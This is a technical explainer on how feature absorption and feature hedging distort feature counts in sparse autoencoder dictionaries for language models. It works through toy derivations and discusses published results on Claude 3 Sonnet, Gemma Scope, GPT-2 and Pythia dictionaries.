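# Feature absorption and feature hedging: how they distort feature counts in sparse autoencoders

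## Sparse dictionaries and what a feature count measures

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal state of a larger one. It converts a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret individually into a handful of active units, many of which people can label. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a unit that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and another that responds to bugs in computer code. Researchers call the full set of units a dictionary, and they often treat it as a list of the concepts the larger network represents.

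Training introduces two errors into this inventory, feature absorption and feature hedging. In absorption, a unit for a general concept fails to activate in some cases because a unit for a more specific concept activates instead. In hedging, a dictionary with too few units blends related concepts. With either error, a dictionary can have millions of well-labelled entries and still misrepresent what the network contains.

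### Activations, features and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model's state for one token is a vector, typically of hundreds or thousands of numbers called activations. Most interpretability work assumes that the model represents a concept as a direction in the space of such vectors, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. A concept represented this way is called a feature. For the word "short", the sum might include one direction for that word, another for "starts with S", and others for grammar and meaning.

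A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, small networks learned to do this when the features were sparse, meaning that each one was absent from most inputs. The features' directions can't then all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another, and activating one changes the measured values of others.

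The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The network represents feature A as +1 and feature B as −1, so the sign of the activation shows which feature is present. If both are present, they cancel and the activation is zero, as it is when neither is present. If each feature appears independently on 1 percent of inputs, this code fails on one input in ten thousand.

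In practice, the number of dimensions therefore does not limit the number of features. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so anyone training a dictionary has to guess how large to make it.

### The sparse autoencoder

Take an activation vector $x$. A dictionary with $M$ units computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

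The first equation, the encoder, gives each unit a score. The function $\sigma$ sets low scores to zero, so $f$ is a list of $M$ numbers, most of them zero. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions plus a constant. $M$ is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in $x$.

Much of the literature uses "features" for both these learned units and the concepts inside the network, which causes a good deal of confusion about counting. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call the learned units latents in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. A latent may or may not correspond to a feature. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The equations do not require the two directions to match.

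Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. Without some pressure towards sparsity, a dictionary with enough latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly using meaningless directions.

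Designs differ in how they encourage sparsity. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' activations, so the dictionary can lower it by using fewer latents or by making activations smaller than they should be. Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction before summing, because otherwise the dictionary could lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening directions to match. TopK has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the $K$ highest scores on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK makes the same selection across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one as long as the average stays at $K$. The Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each latent and penalizes the number of active latents directly.

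Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one input. A lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. In the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, out of as many as 34 million.

### Why anyone wants the count

Interest in counting features comes largely from AI safety. Testing can show that a model does something dangerous, but no finite set of tests can show that it never will. A researcher with a complete list of the model's features could instead establish that none of them represents, say, an intention to deceive. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested a version of this plan. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, questions the plan's assumption that a network's workings consist entirely of features one could list.

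Even if that assumption holds, the plan requires a complete list whose entries match their labels. Near-duplicates inflate the count and make the list look more complete than it is. An entry labeled "deception" that fires on most cases of deception but misses some is arguably worse than no such entry, since people who notice a gap can at least search for what is missing.

### Four numbers that pass for a feature count

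Width is the number of latents in the dictionary. The researcher picks it before training, so it carries no information about the network. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million.

Some of those latents never fire. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it stayed silent over a sample of ten million tokens. By that test, about 2 percent of the latents were dead in the narrowest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the widest. The 34-million dictionary thus had about 12 million live latents, so a 32-fold increase in width produced roughly an 11-fold increase in live latents. *ELROND* (2026) found a smaller gain in an image-generating diffusion model. When width increased 32-fold, with the number of active latents per input fixed at 32, the number of latents that ever fired rose about sixfold, from 1,497 to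 9,228. That experiment used only 50,000 training inputs for a single concept, which may have left little for the larger dictionaries to learn.

The share of dead latents also depends on how the dictionary is trained. Shi and colleagues cite GPT-4 dictionaries with 16 million latents, in which a remedy for dead latents kept the share to 7 percent. Without a remedy, up to 90 percent can die at that width. A latent for a concept that appears once in fifty million tokens would also probably look dead in a ten-million-token sample.

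The number of live latents is still not the number of distinct features. A "San Francisco" latent in the 1-million-latent dictionary corresponds to two latents in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. Those eleven may reflect finer distinctions that Claude 3 Sonnet represents, or the dictionary may have split one feature into pieces because doing so lowers the loss. Splitting can lower the loss even when there are no finer features to find. In a result that Shi and colleagues describe, Makelov and colleagues generated data from exactly two features, and a dictionary with 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best possible dictionary with two. The Gemma Scope collection has more than 30 million latents, and Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of them probably overlap.

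Feature counts also call for caution because retraining a dictionary can produce different latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine dictionaries for the small language model Pythia-160M that differed only in their random initialization. About 35 percent of the latents in one of them had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Each dictionary may capture a different part of a larger set of features, or many latents may correspond to no feature at all. The count from a single dictionary cannot distinguish between these explanations.

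Feature counts do level off under some conditions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets finer. It tested a network with 64 hidden neurons on an artificial task that limits the number of meaningful features. With a moderate L1 penalty, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a very weak penalty, it kept climbing at every width tested, and with a very strong one, it collapsed. A stable count therefore depends on the researcher's choice of penalty, and in a full-sized language model there is no known feature count to check that choice against.

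Coverage measures what share of a list of concepts, such as chemical elements or cities, have a latent that passes some test. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt naming each concept, took the five most active latents on the last token, had the model describe each latent, and asked a human rater whether any description identified the concept or some subset of it. In the 34-million-latent dictionary, they found latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model can name every borough when asked.

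Of the four numbers, coverage is the only one with an outside standard, but it is still easy to misread. A missing latent does not prove that the dictionary has lost the information, because several latents can specify a concept jointly. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A latent that passes may also be unreliable, because the test uses only one prompt per concept. A latent that fires on that prompt passes even if it fails on a third of the other cases. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring how reliably a latent fires on all the text that fits its label. Absorption makes latents fail on some of that text, so coverage can miss it.

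### Splitting, absorption and hedging

One feature is the parent of another, its child, when the child is present only if the parent is. "Starts with S" is the parent of "the word *short*", since every occurrence of "short" starts with S but most words that start with S are not "short". Such hierarchies are common in language, for example from animals to dog breeds and from countries to streets.

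Feature splitting happens when a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries had separate latents for capital L and lowercase l, where a narrower dictionary might have a single "starts with L" latent. They regard this sort of splitting as mostly harmless. The latent count goes up by one, but the two latents together still cover every word that begins with L, and inspecting them shows which words each one covers.

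Absorption is harder to see. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, the same researchers found a latent that fires on most tokens beginning with S and appears to be a plain "starts with S" detector, but it doesn't fire on "short". A second latent, which fires on variants of the word "short", is active there instead. Its decoder direction contains part of the "starts with S" direction, so the reconstruction is still correct. The dictionary uses one active latent where representing the two features separately would take two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. In a milder form, partial absorption, the "starts with S" latent fires on "short" but more weakly than it should.

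The usual way of labelling latents misses absorption. A researcher looks at the text on which a latent fires most strongly, sees words beginning with S, and labels the latent "starts with S". This shows whether the latent fires on the wrong things, but it reveals little about recall, the share of true cases on which the latent fires, because the words it skips never appear in that text. Checking the decoder direction doesn't help either, since the parent feature's latent can have a perfectly good decoder direction while its encoder misses some cases.

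Hedging can occur in a narrower dictionary that has room for a "starts with S" latent but none for "short". Ideally, the latent would track only "starts with S". Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Feature Hedging* that squared error instead pushes it to tilt slightly towards the "short" direction. Since "short" only appears alongside "starts with S", this tilt recovers some of what is missing on "short". It also adds a trace of "short" to "snake" and "silver", which causes a small error on those words. When many features are untracked, each latent picks up many such traces, which look like noise. If two features tend not to occur together, the trace is negative.

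Whether a blend counts as a mistake also depends on the network. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may itself merge correlated features, and a dictionary that merges them too then describes the network correctly, even though it differs from a human list of concepts.

Chanin and colleagues set hedging against absorption as follows:

| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
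| Cause | Pressure towards sparsity | Squared reconstruction error |
| Effect of width | Worse in wider dictionaries | Worse in narrower dictionaries |
| Effect on encoder and decoder | Asymmetric: the parent's encoder direction gains an exception, and the child's decoder direction gains the parent's direction | Symmetric: the same foreign component enters both |
| Relation required between the features | Hierarchy: the child appears only with the parent | Any correlation, positive or negative |

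Each row is a claim by Chanin and colleagues that an experiment could contradict. If the row on width is right, no dictionary width avoids both problems. Widening a dictionary would reduce blending and add specific latents, increasing both the number of live latents and the coverage of rare concepts. But each new specific latent would be another place where a general latent could fail to fire. Chanin and colleagues also expect hedging to be normal in dictionaries for language models because, they argue, even very wide ones miss features and nearly every feature correlates with another.

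## Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

The claim that sparsity causes absorption rests on a short proof in the appendix to *A is for Absorption*. Chanin and colleagues describe a family of dictionaries that varies smoothly from no absorption to full absorption. As absorption increases, reconstruction stays perfect and the sparsity penalty falls, so training pushes the dictionary towards absorption.

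### One parent and one child

Suppose a parent feature, such as "starts with S", has direction $f_1$, and a child feature, such as "short", has direction $f_2$. These directions are orthogonal unit vectors in activation space, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. The child never appears without the parent, so there are three possible inputs. With probability $p_{10}$ the parent appears alone and the activation vector is $f_1$. With probability $p_{11}$ both appear and the vector is $f_1 + f_2$. Otherwise the vector is zero.

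The dictionary has two latents and no constant terms. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child's latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$ every direction matches its feature, so the dictionary is correct. At $\delta = 1$ the parent's latent detects "starts with S, but isn't *short*", and the child's latent adds both directions to the reconstruction.

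To find how strongly a latent fires, take the dot product of its encoder direction with the input and replace any negative result with zero. When the parent appears alone, its latent fires at 1, the child's latent stays off, and the decoder returns $f_1$. When both appear, the child's latent fires at 1 and the parent's fires at only $1-\delta$, because the $-\delta f_2$ in its encoder cancels part of the signal. The decoder then returns

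$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2,$$

which is exactly the input, whatever the value of $\delta$. The reconstruction error is zero for the whole family, and only the sparsity term distinguishes one member from another.

Under an L1 penalty, that term is the average sum of the activations. The sum is 1 when the parent appears alone and $2-\delta$ when both appear, so the average is

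$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

Suppose the parent is present on 25 percent of inputs and the child on 5 percent, so that $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The sparsity penalty is 0.30 for the correct dictionary, 0.275 for a half-absorbed one and 0.25 for a fully absorbed one. It falls at a constant rate, $p_{11}$, as absorption increases, so training meets no barrier. A smaller penalty coefficient weakens the pull towards absorption but can't reverse it. Chanin and colleagues trained small dictionaries on synthetic data with these probabilities, and the dictionaries learned the absorbed solution.

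Absorption leaves the number of live latents at two in this example, but it lowers the recall of the parent's latent from 100 percent to 80 percent. Of every hundred inputs, 25 contain the parent, and its latent now fires on only 20 of them. The same algebra works for several children that never appear together. If five such children, each present on 5 percent of inputs, account for all the parent's cases and all five absorb it, the parent's latent never fires.

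Other ways of enforcing sparsity also lead to absorption. A penalty on the number of active latents, as in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, doesn't fall with partial absorption, because a latent firing at $1-\delta$ still counts as active. It falls only at $\delta = 1$, when the average number of active latents drops from 0.30 to 0.25. A TopK dictionary has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its $K$ slots on joint inputs, and another latent can use that slot to reconstruct something else.

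### How far the proof reaches

The proof compares dictionaries within one family, and Shi and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. They also note that, for simplicity, it assumes that features are at right angles and have strengths of exactly 1, that there are no constant terms, and that decoder directions can have any length.

The assumption about length is the most questionable. At $\delta = 1$ the child's decoder direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, which exploits a loophole in the plain L1 penalty. Templeton and colleagues closed this loophole by including decoder length in the penalty, and others close it by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. If absorption lowered the penalty only because of this loophole, either change would eliminate absorption.

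It survives both. With decoder directions of length 1, the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to produce the same reconstruction, and the cost of a joint input becomes

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

This decreases monotonically from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ at $\delta = 1$. In the example, the average penalty drops from 0.30 to about 0.271, a reduction of about 0.029 instead of 0.05. The geometry is that of a unit square, where the path between opposite corners has length 2 along two sides and $\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal.

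*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) makes the general point that whenever an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing at that input could explain it equally well with less total activation. For the two-feature example, this idea also extends the proof beyond the one family of dictionaries it covers. If decoder directions have length 1 and the dictionary has no constant term, the activations that reconstruct a vector exactly can't sum to less than the vector's length. The fully absorbed dictionary reaches that minimum on both kinds of input, with a total activation of 1 for the parent alone and $\sqrt{2}$ for the pair, so no dictionary that reconstructs these inputs perfectly can have a lower L1 penalty.

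Assuming right angles also mostly just simplifies the arithmetic. If the two directions were 60 degrees apart, their sum would have length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, which is still below 2. The reduction in the penalty disappears only when the directions coincide.

The outcome changes when feature strengths vary. Suppose the parent's strength is $s$ on a joint input while the child's stays at 1. The parent's latent then fires at $s - \delta$, and the reconstruction stays exact as long as $\delta$ is no larger than $s$. If $\delta$ is larger, the child's latent adds more of the parent's direction than the input contains. Training therefore tends to stop short of full absorption, and the parent's latent fires weakly on joint inputs to make up the difference. Chanin and colleagues explain partial absorption this way.

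### Why hierarchies are the cheap case

A dictionary could reduce activation in the same way for any two features that often appear together, whether or not they form a hierarchy. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, made this argument informally before Chanin and colleagues named absorption. In Till's example, a dictionary has three latents for three features, two common and one rare. Ideally, each feature would get its own latent, but the dictionary may instead learn "feature 1 alone", "feature 2 alone" and "features 1 and 2 together", leaving the rare feature with no latent.

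Rough arithmetic shows when that would happen. Suppose the decoder directions have length 1, the penalty coefficient is 0.1, and features 1 and 2 appear together on 5 percent of inputs. A latent for the pair lowers the average loss by about $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.59 \approx 0.003$. Dropping the rare feature raises the loss by about 0.9 each time that feature appears, because the squared error rises by 1 and the penalty falls by 0.1. The swap therefore lowers the average loss if the rare feature appears on fewer than about one input in 300. Most of the concepts people would like to find in a language model are probably rarer than that, though a wider dictionary has more latents available.

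When features form a hierarchy, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without an extra latent. Two features that can appear alone or together produce three combinations, so a dictionary needs three latents, one for each. A parent and its child produce only two combinations, "parent without child" and "parent with child", and the dictionary already has two latents. Absorption uses the same width as the correct solution, so the dictionary doesn't have to drop a rare feature to make room.

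Till's argument may also explain feature splitting. Anthropic's early dictionaries contained latents such as "the token *the* in mathematical prose" and "the token *the* in physics writing", and wider dictionaries contained even finer versions. Anthropic's researchers suspected that they were getting closer to the features the network really uses. Till thought it more likely that the network has separate features for the word and for the subject matter, and that wider dictionaries had room for more combinations of them. If so, a growing latent count measures how many combinations are common enough to get their own latent, which can far exceed the number of features.

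### A condition on pairs of latents

Chanin and colleagues start from known features and ask how a dictionary represents them, while Dorrell starts from the finished dictionary and asks which sets of latents could coexist in an optimal one. Dorrell's analysis assumes an L1 penalty, decoder directions of length 1 and nonnegative activations, but makes no assumption about how the data arose. It also ignores the encoder, so it describes an idealized dictionary in which every input gets the best possible activations.

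Suppose there are two latents, A and B, and B fires only when A does, as a "labrador" latent would alongside a "dog" latent. We can move a little of A's contribution to B without changing the reconstruction. On every input, we lower A's activation by a small fraction $\epsilon$ of B's activation, and we add $\epsilon$ times A's decoder direction to B's decoder direction. A's activation never goes below zero, because A is on whenever B is.

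The penalty does change. Let $m$ be B's average activation over all inputs and $\theta$ the angle between the two decoder directions. A's average activation falls by $\epsilon m$. B's decoder direction is now slightly too long, and shrinking it back to length 1 means raising B's activations, which costs about $\epsilon m\cos\theta$. The net saving is

$$\epsilon\, m\,(1-\cos\theta),$$

which is positive unless the two directions are identical. Since a small change always lowers the loss, a dictionary with both latents isn't at a minimum. A "dog" latent that fires on every dog and a "labrador" latent that fires on every labrador can't both belong to an optimal dictionary, whatever the angle between them.

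The outcome differs if B sometimes fires without A. On those inputs A is already at zero, so its activation can't fall. The dictionary could get round this by raising A's activation slightly on every input and subtracting the same amount through its constant term, but that costs something too. If $M$ is the strongest activation B reaches while A is off, the extra cost is $\epsilon M$. The two latents can therefore coexist only if

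$$M \geq m\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

Dorrell derives a version of this condition for any number of latents at once.

This condition is easy to meet. A latent that fires at strength 1 on one input in a hundred has an average activation of 0.01. If its direction is at right angles to the other latent's, the inequality holds as long as the latent fires alone on at least one input at a strength of 0.01 or more. The condition therefore excludes almost nothing except strict hierarchies. It is necessary but not sufficient, so a pair that meets it may still be unstable for another reason.

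### Splitting and absorption as two ways out

A dictionary can avoid the problem by turning a hierarchy into categories that never overlap. Dorrell shows that latents for mutually exclusive categories are stable when their directions are at right angles and some inputs belong to no category. If about half or more of the inputs belong to no category, the latents are stable whatever their directions.

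Splitting and absorption both avoid activating a general latent and a specific one on the same input. Splitting drops the general latent, so the dictionary has latents for labradors, poodles and other breeds but none for dogs. Absorption keeps a latent that looks like "dog" but fires only on dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others". The main practical difference is that a researcher can see the loss of the general latent after splitting but not after absorption.

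A network that represents "dog" and ten breeds has eleven features. Splitting produces ten latents, so an inventory based on them misses the general concept. Absorption produces eleven, the right number, but the "dog" latent has the wrong meaning. If the ten breeds cover every dog in the data, that latent never fires and researchers would class it as dead. For a strict hierarchy, then, no optimal dictionary of this kind lists the parent and all its children correctly, even if it is wider.

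*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) examines the same pattern in terms of the training process. In its example, one latent captures only border collies and another responds to the three remaining breeds. According to its theorem, such patterns are partial minima of the training loss, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. This would help explain why absorption persists in carefully trained dictionaries, since training may not easily move a dictionary away from such a point.

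### A check on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the pair condition on a published dictionary with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The dictionary was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. On about 65,000 tokens of that text, roughly 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5 percent of tokens, which gave 14 million ordered pairs. None of these pairs violated the condition, and neither did any of the 77 million pairs found with a cutoff of 0.2 percent.

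To check that the test could fail, Dorrell ran the same dictionary on material it had not been trained for. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. Applying the dictionary to other layers of GPT-2 also produced violating pairs, 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4.

The violations don't correspond to hierarchies of meaning. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text, it fires so widely that it is active whenever a latent for the grammar of "as" and "like" fires, so the grammar latent looks like its child. On the English training data, the same kind of grammar latent almost always fires on its own. In the code example, the parent responds to stray spaces, and the child responds to islands and beaches in ordinary English.

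The theory predicts the absence of violations on the training data, but this result supports the theory less than the 14 million pairs might suggest. One token can be enough for a pair to pass, so the test would miss a pair that is hierarchical in all but a few noisy cases. The cutoff also removes most of the latents where one would expect absorption, since a latent for a single uncommon word like "short" fires on far fewer than 0.2 percent of tokens. A network whose features formed no strict hierarchies would also pass. The result therefore shows that the trained dictionary has no strictly nested pairs among its frequent latents, but not that absorption removed them.

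### A threshold for a different kind of absorption

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for when absorption becomes worthwhile. It uses "absorption" for something close to the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption*, where the child keeps its latent and the parent's latent develops gaps. In the setting *HiPACE* analyzes, one parent latent replaces the latents of all the children.

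Their model has a parent direction $v$ of unit length and several children. Child $i$ has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $r_i$ is a unit vector unique to that child and $\alpha$ sets how distinctive the children are. The $r_i$ are orthogonal to one another and to $v$. When $k$ children are present at once, the activation vector is $kv + \alpha \sum_i r_i$, where the sum is over those $k$ children.

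The formula compares two dictionaries under a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs the vector exactly and uses $k$ latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with a single latent for $v$ loses everything that distinguishes the children, which adds a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$, but it uses one latent. Its cost is $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$. The single parent latent is at least as cheap when

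$$\lambda \geq \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With four active children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold for $\lambda$ is $0.25 \times 4/3 \approx 0.33$. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss is 1.2 with the children's latents and 1.3 with the parent's, so the children's latents remain. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the losses are 1.6 and 1.4, so the parent's latent replaces them. With only one child active, the parent's latent never gives a lower loss, because both options use one latent and the parent's leaves an error.

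In the proof about $\delta$, any positive penalty favors absorption, even with only one child, and the reconstruction stays perfect. Here the penalty must exceed a threshold, at least two children must appear on the same input, and the dictionary discards information. The effect on a count also differs, since a whole family of latents shrinks to one.

Zhang and colleagues first checked the formula on synthetic data. They varied the size of the family and $\alpha^2$ over 30 combinations, drew 20,000 samples for each, and computed which option had the lower loss on every sample with at least two active children. The penalty at which the parent had the lower loss on half of these samples was within 5.3 percent of the formula's value in all 30 combinations. This confirms the algebra and the use of the most common value of $k$ to stand for a whole dataset, but it doesn't test training, because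 it involved no trained dictionaries. They then trained TopK dictionaries on 16 combinations, and in 12 the crossover appeared roughly where the formula predicted. In the other four, which had the largest families, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for what distinguished the children.

The evidence from a language model is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used public TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M and built families of nouns, such as fruits, from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. For each family, they measured how closely the dictionary's decoder directions matched the family's shared direction, then subtracted how closely they matched the directions of its members. If the theory also holds for language models, this difference should be smaller for families with a higher estimated threshold.

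The exact measure was chosen on 50 families, then applied unchanged to new ones. After controlling for family size, the rank correlation between threshold and gap was −0.605 across 75 families at layer 6 and −0.914 across 41 at layer 11. Families assembled from unrelated words didn't show correlations this strong.

These effects are large and in the predicted direction, but Zhang and colleagues developed the measure only after their preregistered one had failed. The preregistered measure was the share of a family's words that activate the same top latent, and a correlation of −0.6 or lower would have counted as success. The correlation was +0.41. The researchers traced much of this to family size, since any one latent is more likely to be the top latent for every word in a small family. The later measure also defines the family direction differently at the two layers.

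Testing on new families guards against a measure that happened to fit the first 50. It does less to rule out a correlation that arises because the estimated threshold and the gap both depend on the same activations. Some of the correlation could come from how the network arranges its word families and have little to do with dictionary training. The estimate also uses the number of children in the family in place of the number active at once. The formula is correct for its own model, but it is uncertain how well it applies to dictionaries for real networks.

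### Three meanings of absorption

Zhang and colleagues are careful to separate three things that researchers have called absorption:

| Notion | Question | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Does the dictionary represent the family through a shared parent direction? | The threshold of Zhang and colleagues |
| Per-sample firing | Does a child's latent fire on a particular input where the child is present? | The preregistered measure that failed |
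| Subset skipping | Does a latent miss some of the cases that fit its label? | The gaps that Chanin and colleagues found |

The threshold predicts only structural absorption. The four mismatched synthetic cases suggest that even when a dictionary contains a parent latent, the children's latents can still fire on many inputs, so the dictionary's contents don't determine which latents fire on any one input.

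Their account of subset skipping looks mistaken. They describe it as a child's latent missing cases, and attribute it to hedging under an L1 penalty. In the example from *A is for Absorption*, however, the parent's latent misses cases. Hedging also can't be the cause in the proof about $\delta$, because hedging reduces reconstruction error and every dictionary in that family already has zero error.

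A dictionary can keep a latent for every dog breed while its "dog" latent stays silent on all of them. That dictionary has no structural absorption in Zhang and colleagues' sense, but it has as much subset skipping as possible. The absorption rates that Chanin and colleagues report for language models count skipped cases, so a dictionary trained safely below $\lambda_c$ could still have a high absorption rate by their measure.

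## Why a narrow dictionary blends correlated features

Absorption requires latents for both the parent and child features. If the child has no latent, some reconstruction error is unavoidable, and minimizing squared error tilts the parent's latent towards the child, even with no sparsity penalty. A short calculation gives the exact size of this tilt.

### One latent for two features

Suppose again that $f_1$ is a parent feature and $f_2$ its child. Their directions are orthogonal and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. The parent appears alone on 30 percent of inputs and with the child on 10 percent, and the remaining inputs are zero. The dictionary has a single latent and no constant terms. To keep the algebra short, its encoder and decoder share one direction $l$ of length 1 (tied weights).

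The latent fires at $l \cdot x$, and the reconstruction is $(l \cdot x)\,l$, the projection of the input onto the line through $l$. By Pythagoras, the squared error is $\|x\|^2 - (l \cdot x)^2$. Its average over all inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - l^{\top} M\, l, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[x x^{\top}].$$

$M$ is the second-moment matrix. Here its diagonal entries give how often each feature appears, and its off-diagonal entries give how often the two appear together:

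$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the second term of the error depends on $l$, so the best latent is the unit vector that maximizes $l^{\top} M\, l$. This vector is the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue, and here it equals $0.957 f_1 + 0.290 f_2$. The coefficients are the latent's cosine similarities with the parent and the child.

| | Latent matches the parent | Best latent |
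|---|---|---|
| Error when the parent appears alone | 0 | 0.084 |
| Error when both appear | 1 | 0.445 |
| Average error | 0.100 | 0.070 |

If the latent tilts from the parent toward the child by a small angle $\theta$, the error on inputs with only the parent rises by about $\theta^2$, while the error on inputs with both features falls by about $2\theta$. For small enough $\theta$, the average error therefore falls, however rare the child is.

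If $p_{10}$ is the probability that the parent appears alone and $p_{11}$ the probability that both appear, the best angle satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{11}}{p_{10}}.$$

The tilt is zero only if the child never appears, and it approaches 45 degrees, an equal mixture, as the parent appears alone less and less often. Chanin and colleagues got the same answer from a quadratic equation for the mixing weights. With these probabilities, the equation gives the parent a weight of 0.77 and the child 0.23, which is the same direction, not yet scaled to length 1.

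In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for every mixture of the two features, and the curve has a single minimum between the parent and the equal mixture. They also swapped the probabilities, so that the parent appeared alone on 10 percent of inputs and with the child on 30 percent. The formula then gives a tilt of 40 degrees, which lowers the average error from 0.300, for a latent pointing along the parent, to 0.046. When they trained a one-latent dictionary on data with $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, the child's component was about a quarter of the parent's, close to the 0.24 that the formula predicts.

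The blending depends on squaring the error. If the loss were the plain length of the error, a small tilt would add about $\theta$ to the loss on the 30 percent of inputs with the parent alone and remove about $\theta$ on the 10 percent with both, so the pure latent would have the lower loss. Chanin and colleagues also plotted this loss, with probabilities of 35 and 20 percent, and found its lowest point at the pure parent. This no longer holds when the child accompanies the parent most of the time.

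A hedged latent can be hard to spot. In this example it fires on the same inputs as a pure one, so its recall is perfect, and the dictionary has one latent either way. Only the activation strengths differ, at 0.96 for the parent alone and 1.25 for both features. A researcher who labels latents by their top-activating text would see only "short" examples, and might list a "short" latent instead of a "starts with S" one.

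When a parent feature has many child features, the latent contains less of each child. Suppose a "dog" feature appears on 40 percent of inputs, and each dog is one of 40 equally common breeds, none of which has its own latent. The best latent then has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with "dog" and 0.025 with each breed.

### Why a sparsity penalty leaves the blend in place

A penalty on the number of active latents can't discourage this blend, because both the pure latent and the hedged one fire on 40 percent of inputs. An L1 penalty is only slightly higher for the hedged latent, which has an average activation of 0.412, compared with 0.400 for the pure one. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, hedging adds about 0.001 to the penalty and reduces the error by 0.030.

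A much larger L1 coefficient doesn't help either. The pure latent has a lower total loss than the hedged one only when the coefficient exceeds about 2.6. But once the coefficient passes 1, the dictionary would do better with no active latent, because a pure latent reduces the error by 0.4 and adds 0.4 times the coefficient to the penalty. This agrees with the loss curves in *Feature Hedging*, where adding an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 did not move the minimum.

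The penalty does more to prevent blending when the child can also appear without the parent. A latent with a positive component of $f_2$ then fires weakly on inputs that contain only $f_2$, and each extra activation adds to the penalty. If the correlation is weak and the penalty strong, the pure latent can have the lower loss. For negatively correlated features, the blend is negative, and a negative component in the encoder causes no extra firing, so the penalty again does little to prevent blending.

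### What the constant term takes up

Real dictionaries also have a constant term in the decoder, usually called the bias. Chanin and colleagues describe it as a latent that is always on, which makes every other feature its child. The bias therefore hedges like any other parent.

Suppose $f_2$ appears on 20 percent of inputs, independently of everything else, and has no latent. If the bias contains no $f_2$, the average squared error from this feature is 0.20. The error is lowest when the bias contains 0.2 of $f_2$, the feature's mean. This adds a small error on the 80 percent of inputs without the feature but reduces the error on the rest, so the average falls to 0.16. The dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues trained learned this bias.

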